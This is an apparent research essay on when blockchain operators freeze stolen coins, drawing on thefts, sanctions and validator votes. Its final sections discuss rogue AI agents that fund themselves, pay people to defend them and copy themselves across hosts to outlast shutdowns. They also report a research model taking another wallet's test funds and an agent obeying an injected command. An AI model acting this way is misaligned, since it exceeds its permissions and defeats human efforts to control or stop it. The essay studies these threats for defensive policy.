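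Polygon Labs scheduled the rehearsal for 3 December 2026 and the fork for 10 December, six weeks after the theft. The test software was still a beta version. If the fork happens on that date, Polygon's operators will have taken slightly longer to fork than Ethereum's users did in 2016, in a case involving about a tenth as much money.

Neutralists have reason to object to the plan even if all five holders are thieves. The plan writes five chosen addresses into Polygon's rules, which fails Buterin's test of neutrality. It also puts unrelated incidents into one upgrade, so an operator who accepts the evidence about Binance but doubts the evidence about Polymarket cannot approve only the Binance recovery. Once the fork takes effect, a holder who disputes the accusation can no longer move anything with the old key.

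### Coins that sat still for weeks

After the Bybit theft, Ethereum's developers could say that the stolen coins were already moving, but that excuse was much weaker after the Binance theft. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that on 7 November the 18,270 bitcoins taken directly from Binance had not moved, and neither had most of the thief's ether. On 20 November the bitcoins, worth about $1.2 billion at that day's price, were still at the same 19 addresses. Most of the ether was in nine large wallets until 17 November.

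For nineteen days, Ethereum's validators could have frozen most of the ether by refusing transactions from a handful of addresses where nobody else had coins. This would have been simpler than the freeze that failed in 2016, because a payment from an ordinary address reveals its sender at once, and developers had prepared the 2016 freeze in less than two weeks. But the thief began emptying the wallets on 17 November without difficulty, so the validators had evidently not blocked the addresses.

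This counts heavily against the idea that a large enough loss brings a rescue. The theft was the largest ever, and the money would probably help pay for North Korean weapons. But the loss posed little threat to ether holders. The thief had well under 1% of all ether, compared with more than 4% for The DAO's attacker in 2016. The victims also had less reason than The DAO's investors to campaign for a fork, because Binance said it had replaced all the missing assets from its own funds and reserves by 13 November.

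It is harder to tell whether principle or the difficulty of organising so many people held Ethereum back. Bitcoin's case is slightly clearer, because most of its computing power works through a small number of mining pools, and pools with a majority of it could have frozen 19 addresses without asking anyone else to upgrade. If the number of people were the only obstacle, this should have been possible within days. Bitcoin's users seem either to object to such a freeze or to care too little about Binance's loss to want one.

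### What happened when the ether moved

Between 17 and 20 November, the thief emptied five of the nine large wallets, moving about 488,000 ether. Most of it went to new addresses in batches of 12,000, so a freeze list with five entries would have needed about 40 to cover the same coins after one round of transfers. The thief converted about 39,000 ether into bitcoin through THORChain, a network for swapping coins between chains.

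By 3 November, Elliptic had traced the stolen money through 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). It found no evidence that AI agents were making the decisions. By 20 November, the count had risen to more than 27,000 wallets, 16 blockchains and about 55 services.

On 18 November, a court in Abu Dhabi granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion, with a list of about 26,000 addresses. Binance can update the list as the funds move and serve notice on the addresses through the blockchain. The order may influence exchanges and token issuers, which have offices and businesses to protect, but a thief who ignores it can still sign a bitcoin payment.

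Some of the bitcoin then went into coinjoins, which are joint payments that hide who paid whom. Suppose ten people each put one bitcoin into a single transaction and each receive one at a new address. An observer can see the ten new addresses but cannot easily tell who owns which. If one of the ten is a thief, operators who want to freeze the stolen coin must either block all ten addresses, nine of which belong to other people, or let the thief spend it.

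Elliptic found that at least 2,310 bitcoins linked to the theft, worth $149 million, had passed through coinjoins by 20 November. Kruw, a service that matches participants without holding their coins, arranged almost all of these coinjoins. Its operator could have turned the thief away, much as a block producer can leave a user out of its blocks, but refused to block the funds (Reiner 2026, *Binance hack*).

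## What if a government asks? Sanctions, FBI notices and THORChain

On 31 October 2026, two days after the Binance theft, the FBI published a list of the thief's addresses and asked the cryptocurrency industry to block them. A government request could produce the agreement that network communities struggle to reach, because everyone gets the same list on the same day, nobody has to persuade thousands of strangers that the accusation is sound, and operators who ignore the request may be penalized. Its effect depends on how many operators the government can reach and whether the law obliges them to act.

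### Tornado Cash and the builders who obeyed

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that hides where coins came from. Many people deposit the same amount, say 10 ether. Each can later withdraw 10 ether to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one.

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, barring Americans from dealing with it. The law firm Steptoe's *Critical Tornado Cash Developments Have Significant Implications* explains that the Treasury relied on two executive orders, one against malicious cyber activity and one against support for North Korea's government. The Treasury said North Korea's Lazarus Group had laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through the service.

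Tornado Cash's programs kept running on every Ethereum node after the sanctions. But most Ethereum validators get their blocks from builders through intermediaries called relays, and the most popular relay at the time left out transactions that involved the listed addresses. By November 2022, most new Ethereum blocks came through relays that did the same. Few validators had made a decision about Tornado Cash itself; they adopted the filtering by choosing a relay, often because it paid well.

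Even so, people could still use Tornado Cash, because a transaction that one validator leaves out can go into the next validator's block. Suppose a share c of block producers refuse a transaction, and the software picks a producer at random for each slot, the 12-second period in which Ethereum adds a block. The chance that the transaction first gets in at slot k is the chance of k − 1 refusals followed by one acceptance:

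P(k) = c^(k − 1) × (1 − c)

The average number of slots it waits is therefore:

Σ k × P(k) = 1 / (1 − c)

| Share of producers who refuse | Average wait | Wait that 95% of transactions stay within |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 seconds | 1 minute |
| 80% | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 1 hour |

If four out of five block producers refuse to include a transaction, the user waits a minute on average. Someone withdrawing coins from Tornado Cash would hardly notice, since users are supposed to leave their coins there for a while anyway.

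A one-minute delay matters more to someone in a hurry. In the first hour after the Binance theft, for example, the thief was rushing to sell dollar tokens before the issuers froze them. A series of 20 trades, each dependent on the one before, would take about 4 minutes if every block producer included them and 20 minutes if four in five refused. Partial refusal could help a token issuer catch a thief, but it does very little against someone willing to wait.

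To exclude a transaction completely, validators with more than half the stake would have to reject any block that contained it. The relays in 2022 only left transactions out of their own blocks and accepted everyone else's.

Some Ethereum users were prepared to punish validators who went that far. In August 2022 a Twitter poll asked what people should do if large staking companies censored transactions to satisfy regulators. Buterin said he had voted to treat this as an attack and destroy the companies' stake by general agreement. Brian Armstrong, the head of the exchange Coinbase, said his company would rather close its staking business than censor. Neither had to follow through, but Buterin was contemplating an emergency measure against specific validators for obeying a government. Neutralists who would never edit a ledger to punish a thief may be willing to edit one to protect neutrality.

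In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law lets the government block property, and the judges decided that programs nobody could own, control or alter were not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

The ruling helped people who write programs and give up control of them, but it does little for most of the networks in this history. Arbitrum's council, for example, can move any user's coins, and Sui's validators can block any address. Stolen coins are also property in the ordinary sense, even on a chain that nobody owns.

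### Making producers include everyone

Ethereum's developers have designed a rule change, EIP-7805, to make filtering like that seen in 2022 much less effective. In each slot, the software would pick 16 validators at random, and each would publish a short list of pending transactions it had seen. The builder of the next block would have to include the listed transactions if they were valid and the block had room. Other validators would refuse to vote for a block that broke this rule.

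Under this rule a transaction needs only one willing validator among the 16. If a share c of validators decline to list it, the chance that all 16 do so is c^16. With 80% declining:

0.8^16 ≈ 2.8%

So the transaction would have about a 97% chance of getting into the next block, up from 20% today, and the average wait would fall from a minute to just over 12 seconds. Even if 95% declined, it would get in more than half the time.

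The calculation assumes that validators who would not list a transaction themselves will still vote for a block that contains it. That was a fair assumption in 2022, when builders and relays did most of the filtering. It would not hold if most validators were determined to exclude someone, because they could vote against any block containing that person's transactions. EIP-7805 would therefore protect users from reluctant builders but not from a hostile majority of validators.

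A builder in the United States can currently obey sanctions by leaving a transaction out of its block, losing only the fee. Under EIP-7805, the whole block would fail if that transaction was on an inclusion list, so the builder would have to include it or stop building. Early in 2026, developers chose the proposal as a main feature of Hegotá, an upgrade planned for after the one they were then finishing.

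### What the FBI asks for

Sanctions are law, but an FBI notice is only a request. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), published on 26 February, five days after the theft, "encourages" private companies to block transactions "with or derived from" the thieves' addresses. It mentions exchanges, bridges, tracing firms, trading and lending applications, and RPC node operators, whose computers pass wallets' transactions on to a network. It doesn't mention miners or validators, and it cites no law requiring anyone to comply.

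The notice listed 51 Ethereum addresses, but the FBI wrote that the thieves had already spread some of the coins over thousands of addresses on several chains. Blocking only the listed 51 would have missed most of the addresses the coins were moving to. Anyone who also tried to block everything "derived from" the listed addresses would have had to trace each payment and decide when a coin that had changed hands several times no longer counted as stolen.

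The FBI's notice after the Binance theft was similar but named the operators of one network, THORChain. According to crypto research regulation lab, the FBI asked trading applications, RPC node operators, instant exchange services and THORChain node operators to block the listed addresses. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* also mentions node operators among those the bureau wanted to act. In AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), Ari Redbord of TRM Labs called the reference to THORChain "pretty extraordinary" and was not sure he had often seen the FBI single out a service like this.

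Companies that were able to freeze coins could respond very quickly. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the Secret Service said it had begun working with the industry to freeze coins within minutes of the attack. Several other platforms answered that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions.

crypto research regulation lab pointed out that the FBI had made clear it wanted operators to screen transactions but had not said which law required it. The likeliest answer is sanctions law, because the US has sanctioned North Korea's government. K2 Integrity's *OFAC Exodus Settlement*, an analysis of a penalty against a maker of wallet software, explains that the Treasury can impose civil penalties under strict liability, which means that an American can be liable without knowing that a transaction broke the rules. Knowledge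 makes the penalty worse, as does failing to report a violation.

An FBI notice probably creates no new duty for an American operator, but it makes an existing one harder to overlook. An operator who processes a payment from a listed address can no longer say that the address looked like any other, because the FBI has named who it thinks is behind it. It is less clear whether running a node counts as providing a service to everyone whose transactions pass through it.

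### How THORChain works

*THORChain* (Pickering, 2026) describes the network as a way to exchange real bitcoin for real ether without a bridge or a trusted intermediary. That makes it attractive to thieves, because most other ways to turn ether into bitcoin go through a company that can ask questions.

Suppose a user wants to swap 10 ether for bitcoin.

1. The user sends the ether to a vault on Ethereum, with a note giving the bitcoin address to pay.
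2. THORChain's operators, who each run a node, watch Ethereum for deposits. Once about two thirds of them have reported this one, the network accepts it.
3. The software works out a price from two pools of coins that investors have supplied. It converts the ether into RUNE, THORChain's own coin, and the RUNE into bitcoin.
4. A group of operators signs a payment of bitcoin from another vault to the user. Each holds one part of the vault's key, and about two thirds of the group must take part.

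The last step makes THORChain's operators more involved than Ethereum's validators. A validator who includes a thief's payment passes on a transaction the thief has already signed, whereas THORChain's operators themselves sign a payment to the thief from a vault they control. Users do not have to trust a single company, as Pickering's description suggests, but they do have to trust the operators.

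It also means that a minority of operators can refuse to sign a payment. If a vault's key has 30 parts and 20 are needed to sign, any 11 operators can hold the payment up. They would have to time this carefully, because by step 4 the network has already taken the user's ether. Keeping the ether and paying nothing would amount to a confiscation, while a refund would give a thief the ether back.

Operators can also vote to stop swaps of a particular coin, which affects everyone who wants to trade it. They had used such powers in January 2025, a month before the Bybit theft, to suspend withdrawals from savings and lending programs that owed customers more than the network could safely pay.

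### Nineteen votes to eighteen

After the Bybit theft, much of the stolen ether passed through THORChain as it was converted into bitcoin. On 27 and 28 February 2025, the two days after the FBI's notice, node operators halted ether trading three times and reopened it each time. The final reopening passed by 19 votes to 18. The other 53 of the 90 nodes did not vote, but this did not block the decision because only votes cast counted.

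THORChain counts votes by node, and one owner can run several nodes. The vote was 19 to 18 for reopening ether trading, so the halt would have had the majority if one node had switched sides. Two wallets were behind 11 of the 19 votes to reopen, which means at most ten owners cast those 19 votes. Without those 11 votes, the result would have been 18 to 8 for keeping ether trading closed.

The people who wanted to stop had practical as well as moral reasons. One operator, known as TCB, argued that once most of the money passing through THORChain was stolen by North Korea, governments would treat it as a national security problem, and that THORChain was not decentralised enough to survive that. A leading developer known as Pluto left the project after operators reversed a halt.

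THORChain's founder, John-Paul Thorbjornsen, said that none of the addresses on the FBI's list had ever used the network and that the thieves were moving money faster than any screening service could follow. He thought it unrealistic to expect a blockchain to censor.

His first point addresses only half of the FBI's request. The FBI had also asked operators to block transactions derived from the listed addresses, since a thief can send coins from a listed address to a new one and swap them from there.

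The second point is stronger. Greig reports, citing the tracing firm Elliptic, that after the Binance theft the launderers moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, a freeze list that operators updated once a day would be about 3,450 wallets out of date by the next update. Elliptic warned that static lists would not catch these wallets. But moving quickly would not get the launderers past a halt of all ether trading, which needs no list. THORChain's operators had halted ether trading three times in two days.

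The halts also show that the number of people was not the main obstacle, since ninety nodes, many with the same owners, stopped the laundering within hours. Enough operators then chose not to keep it stopped, which fits the neutralist view better than the view that only small networks can act. They probably did not act on principle alone, since they earn fees from every swap and the theft had brought a great deal of business. A majority of one, with most nodes not voting, is also weak evidence of what THORChain's operators as a whole believed.

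### The pause that operators chose to end

The same question came up again in autumn 2026, but this time complying required less effort. On 31 October, the day the FBI published its list, a bug stopped swaps on THORChain. Basis Desk's *THORChain Resumes Swaps Amid North Korea Scrutiny* (2026) links the outage to an Ethereum reorganisation and reports that the outage interrupted the laundering of the Binance money. On 3 November operators voted to restore swaps for bitcoin, ether and five other coins.

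In February 2025, operators had to stop a working exchange to keep the thieves out, but this time it had already stopped and they had to vote to let everyone back in. They already knew that the FBI had asked them by name to block the thief. Staying closed indefinitely would have been a lot to ask, because honest users would have lost the service too, but operators could have reopened without ether, the thief's main holding.

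By late November, more than $600 million of the stolen coins had gone through THORChain, according to estimates from Chainalysis and Elliptic cited by AsiaOne. That would be roughly a sixth of the approximately $3.45 billion in stolen funds that escaped the issuers' freezes. The true share may be smaller, because Elliptic said its figure could count some money more than once.

TRM Labs estimated that THORChain had earned up to $1 million in fees from these swaps. That is less than 0.2% of $600 million, far below the 12% the thief lost on the rushed sale of dollar tokens in the first hour. If 90 nodes had shared the fees equally, each would have earned at most about $11,000. An operator who faced even a small chance of a large fine would do better to refuse, so the operators either thought the risk was tiny or cared about something besides the money.

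Chad Barraford, THORChain's technical lead and a co-founder, defended the exchange in a video on 26 November. He said that 98% of its trading served people's "own individual financial freedom and liberty", and that criminals would find another exchange if this one closed.

For $600 million to fit within the other 2%, THORChain would need total trading of at least $30 billion. That total is much more plausible for several years than for November 2026 alone. A neutralist could reply that the percentage does not matter, because a thief will sometimes use a network that is open to everyone, and a very rich thief will account for a large share of its trading.

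Barraford's other argument is partly right. Someone with over a billion dollars to launder and no deadline will try every route, and the launderers were already using others, including a coinjoin service through which Elliptic traced $342 million. But a large thief needs a market with enough coins. If the biggest exchange that doesn't vet its users closes, the thief has to trade more slowly, accept a worse price or use a company that might freeze the money. If the October outage interrupted the laundering, the launderers had no equally good alternative ready that weekend.

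Redbord told Reuters that the laundering could take months or years, and that North Korea would profit even if it cashed out only a fraction of the coins. A three-day pause would therefore achieve little by itself. To make much difference, operators would have to keep the thief out for as long as the coins existed.

### How far the law reaches

No THORChain node operator is known to have been prosecuted over either theft. In March 2025, DL News found no sign that any country was investigating the network or its operators, but noted that authorities could easily find people to pursue, because many operators were publicly known and lived in the United States.

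Governments have prosecuted people over similar services. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's developers, to more than five years in prison in 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Both argued that they did not control what people did with the program. THORChain's operators would find that argument harder to make, since they sign each payment and have repeatedly voted to stop trading.

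A government might not need to reach every node operator. If 60 of 90 nodes must agree before the network accepts a deposit, 31 nodes can block it by refusing. If Americans ran at least 31 nodes, American law could in principle be enough to shut out a thief, even if every other operator objected.

But operators can leave, so pressure on them may change who runs the network without stopping anyone from using it. Suppose Americans run 40 of the 90 nodes and a court orders them to block an address. If they comply, the thief's swaps stop. If 20 of them then leave to avoid the risk and foreigners replace them, only 20 nodes remain under the order, and the swaps resume. Something similar can happen on Ethereum, where a validator who includes a sanctioned user's transaction collects the fee that others have turned down.

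Steptoe notes that the US Treasury can also put a foreign person on its sanctions list without showing any connection to the United States. The listed person then has trouble using banks and exchanges anywhere, which would worry an operator with a business to protect more than it would worry one who works under a false name.

Governments also disagree about whom to exclude. If Ethereum validators with 40% of the stake obeyed an American list and others with 25% obeyed a Chinese one, neither group could keep anyone out. Someone on the American list would wait an average of 20 seconds to get a transaction included, and someone on the Chinese list would wait 16. Law can make up for a lack of agreement in the community only if governments with power over most of the stake name the same target.

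That might happen with a thief as widely condemned as this one, but so far the American government has recovered money mainly through companies. On 23 November the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a forfeiture action for more than $1.1 billion of the stolen coins and said the department had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion in total. Issuers of dollar tokens had frozen nearly all of that total on the night of the theft, before the FBI published any addresses.

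## Would a network act against a known rogue AI agent?

No permissionless network is known to have acted against an AI agent as such. The nearest incident happened on Sepolia, a test copy of Ethereum. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds*, reported in October that an OpenAI research model had used publicly exposed recovery phrases to access another wallet's test coins. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which a wallet can rebuild its private keys. Sepolia coins have no market value, so there was nothing for a network to rescue.

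Marino and Juels describe two costlier mishaps, in which the agents lost money. Lobstar Wilde sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. AIxbt executed an attacker's injected command and sent away $100,000 of ether. Neither agent was rogue, so any forecast of how a network would treat a rogue agent has to start from how networks have treated people and companies.

### What the earlier cases have in common

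| Case | Target identified? | Loss, and who bore it | Time taken or available | Who had to agree | Coins within reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2010 | No | Threatened every holder | 16 hours | One main author, then most miners | All | Undone |
| The DAO, 2016 | Addresses only | Over $50 million, investors | 33 days | Developers, miners, exchanges, users | All | Taken |
| Parity, 2018 | No culprit to stop | 513,000 ether, wallet owners | No deadline | The same | All | Refused |
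| VeChain, 2019 | Addresses only | $6.5 million, the chain's foundation | Days | Node operators | Two thirds | Frozen |
| Steem, 2020 | Justin Sun | None yet | 8 to 10 days | 17 of 21 producers | All | Frozen, then overturned |
| Juno, 2022 | CCN, a business | None yet | Over a month | Most votes | All | Taken |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | Addresses only | $566 million, a bridge | Under 9 hours | 26 validators | Over four fifths | Halted, then blocked |
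| Bybit, 2025 | North Korean group | $1.5 billion, one exchange | Almost none | Most of Ethereum | Already moving | Refused |
| THORChain, 2025 | The same group | None of its own | Two days | 90 nodes | Passing through | Halted, then reopened |
| Sui, 2025 | Addresses only | $223 million, an application | Hours | A third of stake | $162 million | Frozen, then taken |
| Monero, 2025–26 | Qubic | Wasted work, other miners | Eight months | Most large pools | Not about coins | Left alone |
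| Gnosis Chain, 2025 | Addresses only | About $9.4 million, an application | Seven weeks | Validators | About $9.4 million | Frozen, then taken |
| Flow, 2025 | Addresses only | $3.9 million, the chain | Six hours to halt | Validators | Part | Halted, accounts restricted |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | Partly, by police | $292 million, a bridge | Two days | 9 of 12 council members | $71 million | Taken |
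| Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | Addresses only | Users of a neighbouring chain | A day | Validators | About $2.2 million | Taken |
| Binance, 2026, on Bitcoin and Ethereum | North Korean group | $6.3 billion, one exchange | Up to 19 days for most ether | More than half of power or stake | About $2.4 billion | No action |

Operators acted in eleven of these sixteen cases, not counting THORChain, where they changed their minds. In all eleven, at least some of the coins were still within reach. That alone was not enough, because the coins were also within reach in the Parity and Binance cases, where operators did not act.

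Who bore the loss seems to matter more. In nine of the eleven cases, somebody had taken or created coins at the expense of people on the chain or a closely linked one. Three of the five cases without lasting action involved money stolen from an exchange, which most holders of the network's coin could see as somebody else's problem.

Steem and Juno are the only two of the eleven cases in which the target had not stolen anything. In both, other users feared what a very large holder might do with its votes or coins. These two cases are the closest precedents for acting against an AI agent that is rich but has stolen nothing.

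Knowing the target's name made little difference to whether operators acted. In most of the eleven cases, they knew only which addresses held the coins. The number of operators is also a poor predictor, since more than a hundred validators acted on Sui, while the operators of THORChain's 90 nodes reopened the network to the thief. Bitcoin and Ethereum have refused every time since 2016, but they are also the oldest and largest of these networks and the most attached to neutrality, and the table cannot show which of these traits explains the refusals.

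Sixteen cases are very few for this purpose. Even if each of the five factors had only two values, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table could cover at most half of them. The table also includes only cases that made the news, so it probably exaggerates how often operators act.

Elem and Talmon judged that an emergency power could have affected 601 of the incidents they collected. Such a power was used in 130 of these (22%), which accounted for $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion lost. The average loss was about $58 million where a power was used and $4.4 million where none was. This may be because large losses provoke action, or because large projects are more likely to have emergency powers.

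Acting did not always save much. The median success rate was about 26% for actions aimed at an account or one function of an application, and 10% for broader ones. The Sui freeze scored 73%.

### A thief, a swindler and a paying customer

If an AI agent drained an application on Sui or Gnosis Chain, validators would have the same reasons to freeze the coins as they had with human thieves. They would probably freeze them before anyone knew the thief was an AI.

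Marino and Juels imagine a less clear-cut case, in which an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it likes and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. Networks rarely rescue people from swindles. Elem and Talmon thought emergency powers were of no practical use in 94 incidents, with losses of $7.41 billion. These included phishing and "rug pulls", in which a project's founders run off with investors' money. Freezing the agent's address would not end the pyramid scheme, because the scheme's contract would keep taking deposits. The network's operators would have to block the contract, which might also hold the victims' money.

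An agent that sells services and spends its earnings on computing does no direct harm to anyone on the chain, even if it uses the computing to attack hospitals. Elem and Talmon report that Gnosis co-founder Friederike Ernst said in January 2026 that whether the core team might consider intervening depended on the type of exploit and its novelty, the type of application, its security claims and audits, and the share of the chain's money affected. These factors all concern cases where somebody has broken into a program, so they can't be used to decide whether to act against an agent that pays for its computing.

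Freezing such an agent would also lack the most popular justification for intervening, returning money to victims. Elem and Talmon used a program to score online posts from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable). Posts about recovering funds averaged +0.24, and posts about emergency pauses averaged −0.13. This is weak evidence, because each group had only 50 posts and the program relied largely on their vocabulary, but it fits the lopsided vote on Sui.

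Issuers of dollar tokens need less reason to act than networks do. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Circle and Tether freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze until then. A government that wanted to stop an agent's spending would find it much easier to persuade Tether than Ethereum's validators.

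### Tying an address to an agent

Investigators can trace stolen coins from the victim, but they have no such starting point if an agent earned its money. Marino and Juels suggest looking for transaction patterns that indicate a machine, although lawful agents would show the same patterns. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) reports that people had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals, a platform for creating them, by September 2025.

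Even a very accurate test would flag mostly innocent addresses. Suppose a rogue agent controls 100 of a chain's million active addresses, and a test catches 99% of the agent's addresses but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 99 of the agent's addresses and about 1,000 belonging to other people, so only 9% of the flagged addresses would be the agent's. Operators could use such a test to choose which addresses to investigate, but freezing every address it flags would be reckless.

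Public registers of agents are not much help. ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on Ethereum, lets them establish an identity and build a reputation, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that recording a claim on a blockchain does not make it accurate. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined these registers and found manipulated feedback and signs that some parties were posing as many separate ones.

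Cryptographic proof also has limits. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on a public blockchain that signs every change to its recorded state. Each signature ties the change to a registered key but does not identify a human operator or a physical machine. An operator who holds the key can act as the agent, so a criminal with the key could sign a payment and blame the agent for it.

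Better evidence would probably come from outside the chain. A developer who had lost control of an agent might have logs showing its addresses, and a company that rented it a server might have payment records. Ordinary users would have to trust the developer and the company, as Arbitrum's users trusted the police.

Gathering such evidence takes time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. According to the full report on four runs of the exercise, participants learned only in the second turn, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Many thieves would have moved their coins by then.

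How certain operators should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that an address belongs to the agent, H the harm that a correct freeze would prevent, and W the harm of freezing a stranger. Neutralists would add a cost N for the precedent, which the network pays even when the freeze is correct. Freezing is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × W + N

which is the same as:

p > (W + N) / (H + W)

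Suppose H and W are both $10 million. If the precedent costs nothing, operators should freeze once they are more than 50% sure. If it costs $5 million, they need to be more than 75% sure. If it costs $10 million or more, no amount of evidence justifies a freeze. People who agree on the evidence can therefore still disagree about whether to freeze because they estimate the cost of the precedent differently, and better tracing would not resolve that disagreement.

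A short freeze lowers W, because a stranger gets the money back sooner. Operators can therefore reasonably freeze funds on weaker evidence than they would need to confiscate them, provided that somebody reviews the freeze.

### Votes, hired help and admirers

On a small chain, an agent with $10 million could be powerful enough to defend itself. Justin Sun helped to unseat the leaders of Steem with coins that he valued at about that much in March 2020. The attacker on Neutron needed only about $20,000 of voting tokens. On Ethereum, $10 million would buy a negligible share of the stake.

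Staking can also make a target easier to catch. An agent that locked up its money to gain votes might have to wait weeks to withdraw it, as holders did on Juno, which would give its opponents time to organise.

An agent could also pay people to take its side. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions RentaHuman, a platform through which agents can already hire people for physical tasks. Hiring someone to argue in a forum would be no harder. In court, an agent would need a person or company to appear for it because, as the paper notes, legal systems do not recognise AI software as a legal actor.

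Some people would defend an agent without being paid. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 people experienced in deploying agents that hold their own keys, and on ten recorded talks. It describes Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the artist Andy Ayrey that persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in bitcoin. Its fans launched a token whose total value peaked at $1 billion. One interviewee said people trusted such agents because no human held the keys, so nobody would suddenly sell all the coins.

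The interviewees were mostly builders of this technology, who are more likely than most people to admire it. But token holders don't need to admire an agent to defend it, because they would lose money if a freeze destroyed it. They would have the same kind of motive to vote against a freeze as The DAO's investors had to vote for a rescue.

If an agent has human supporters, the authorities could also have someone to deal with. Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold Truth Terminal's assets, with trustees to guide it. A court could give the trustees orders, but Hu and colleagues warn that the creator of a truly rogue agent might not set up any such oversight.

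### What each view predicts

People who think networks act when threatened would expect even Bitcoin or Ethereum to exclude an agent that endangered holders' savings. Their best evidence is Bitcoin's response in 2010, when every holder was at risk. They would not expect a network to act against an agent that only bought computing power.

Neutralists would predict that the large networks would refuse to act even if everyone knew which addresses belonged to the agent. Their best evidence is the Binance theft. The FBI published the addresses and most of the ether stayed in place for over two weeks, but validators did not freeze it. Neutralists could also argue that "rogue" is much harder to define than "stolen", because somebody would have to decide whether an agent had escaped its operator or was doing something its operator preferred to deny.

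People who think only small groups can act would expect issuers to freeze an agent's tokens within about an hour, a council like Arbitrum's to act within a few hours or days, and Bitcoin and Ethereum to do nothing. The response to the Binance theft followed almost exactly that order. This view best predicts where somebody would act, but it does not explain why THORChain's operators let the thief back in.

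All three views suggest that an agent could pay its bills on Bitcoin or Ethereum indefinitely if it did no damage there. They differ on an agent that uses ether to fund enormous damage elsewhere, as in RAND's cyberattack scenario. Holders would then fear for themselves as well as their coins, a situation no network has faced before. The early response would probably be partial filtering, as happened after the Tornado Cash sanctions, but filtering would only delay the agent's payments. A hard fork of Ethereum would be possible, but its supporters would have to persuade far more people than in 2016.

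Some neutralists might accept a rule that applied only to AI agents. Marino and Juels think users are more likely to accept new controls that are carefully limited in this way. But a network can limit a rule to AI agents only if it can tell which addresses belong to them.

### What a freeze leaves running

A freeze can lock the balances at listed addresses, so the agent cannot use them to pay the companies that rent it computers. It can also block the agent's contracts if operators list them. But it cannot delete copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or switch off a machine that the agent has already paid for. It also does not cover anything the agent later earns at a new address.

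Sui's validators and Arbitrum's council have each disabled a wallet at the level of the network, so Qu and colleagues are too sweeping when they write that no one can. Despite that claim, they propose freezing or seizing an agent's funds as a legal remedy. Whether this works depends on which coins the agent holds and where it holds them.

Even a fast freeze can fail to hold stolen funds. During the Balancer thefts of November 2025, the company behind the Sonic chain froze suspected addresses within two hours. According to Elem and Talmon, the attacker still moved 78.5% of the funds, because the freeze blocked direct transfers but not transfers made by another address that the attacker had authorised.

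Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence for AI agents. At Level 1, a human sponsor pays for everything. At Level 2, the agent covers its own costs but depends on a particular host, so shutting down that host can stop it no matter how much money it has. At Level 3, it copies itself across hosts, and at Level 4 it also rewrites its own methods when conditions change. In April 2026, they thought nobody had built a complete version of such an agent, mainly because agents were unreliable over long tasks and struggled to earn a steady profit. Agents have improved since then, so these obstacles are probably smaller now.

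An agent can support itself if its expected income covers its running costs. Suppose it spends $1,000 a day. If it earns $1,200, it can survive losing its savings to a freeze as long as its customers pay it at a new address. If it earns only $800, it needs savings to cover the other $200, so after a freeze it will run out of money once its prepaid computing ends. A freeze is therefore most damaging to an agent that stole or raised a large sum and has little income.

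Changing addresses has a cost too. The agent has to tell its customers where to send their money, and investigators can pose as customers.

Freezing a self-copying agent's money and shutting down its machines work much better together than separately, because the number of copies falls only if they are removed faster than the agent starts new ones. Suppose 100 copies are running, the agent starts six a day, and hosts find and remove five a day. The number grows by one a day. If a freeze cuts the agent's budget so that it can start only four a day, the number falls by one a day and reaches zero after 100 days. If nobody were removing copies, the same freeze would only slow the growth from six a day to four.

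Finding the machines may be the harder part. In 2024 METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied how rogue agents might multiply. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought it would probably be impractical for the authorities to shut down hidden groups of such agents. It gave a specific test for this threat lower priority and concentrated on measuring general autonomy. The agents of 2024 were far weaker than today's, but the point about hidden machines doesn't depend on the agents' capability. Payments on a public chain are visible and might lead investigators to a host they would otherwise have missed.

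*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three more drastic ways to fight a catastrophic AI that has spread around the world: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools built to hunt it. *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025) reports that Vermeer found none of them reliable and all of them liable to cause catastrophic collateral damage. He chose measures that somebody could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. A freeze by a token issuer also meets those criteria and would do bystanders almost no harm by comparison, so a government would have good reason to try it before any of the three. An Ethereum fork doesn't meet the criteria and would do bystanders more harm than a freeze.

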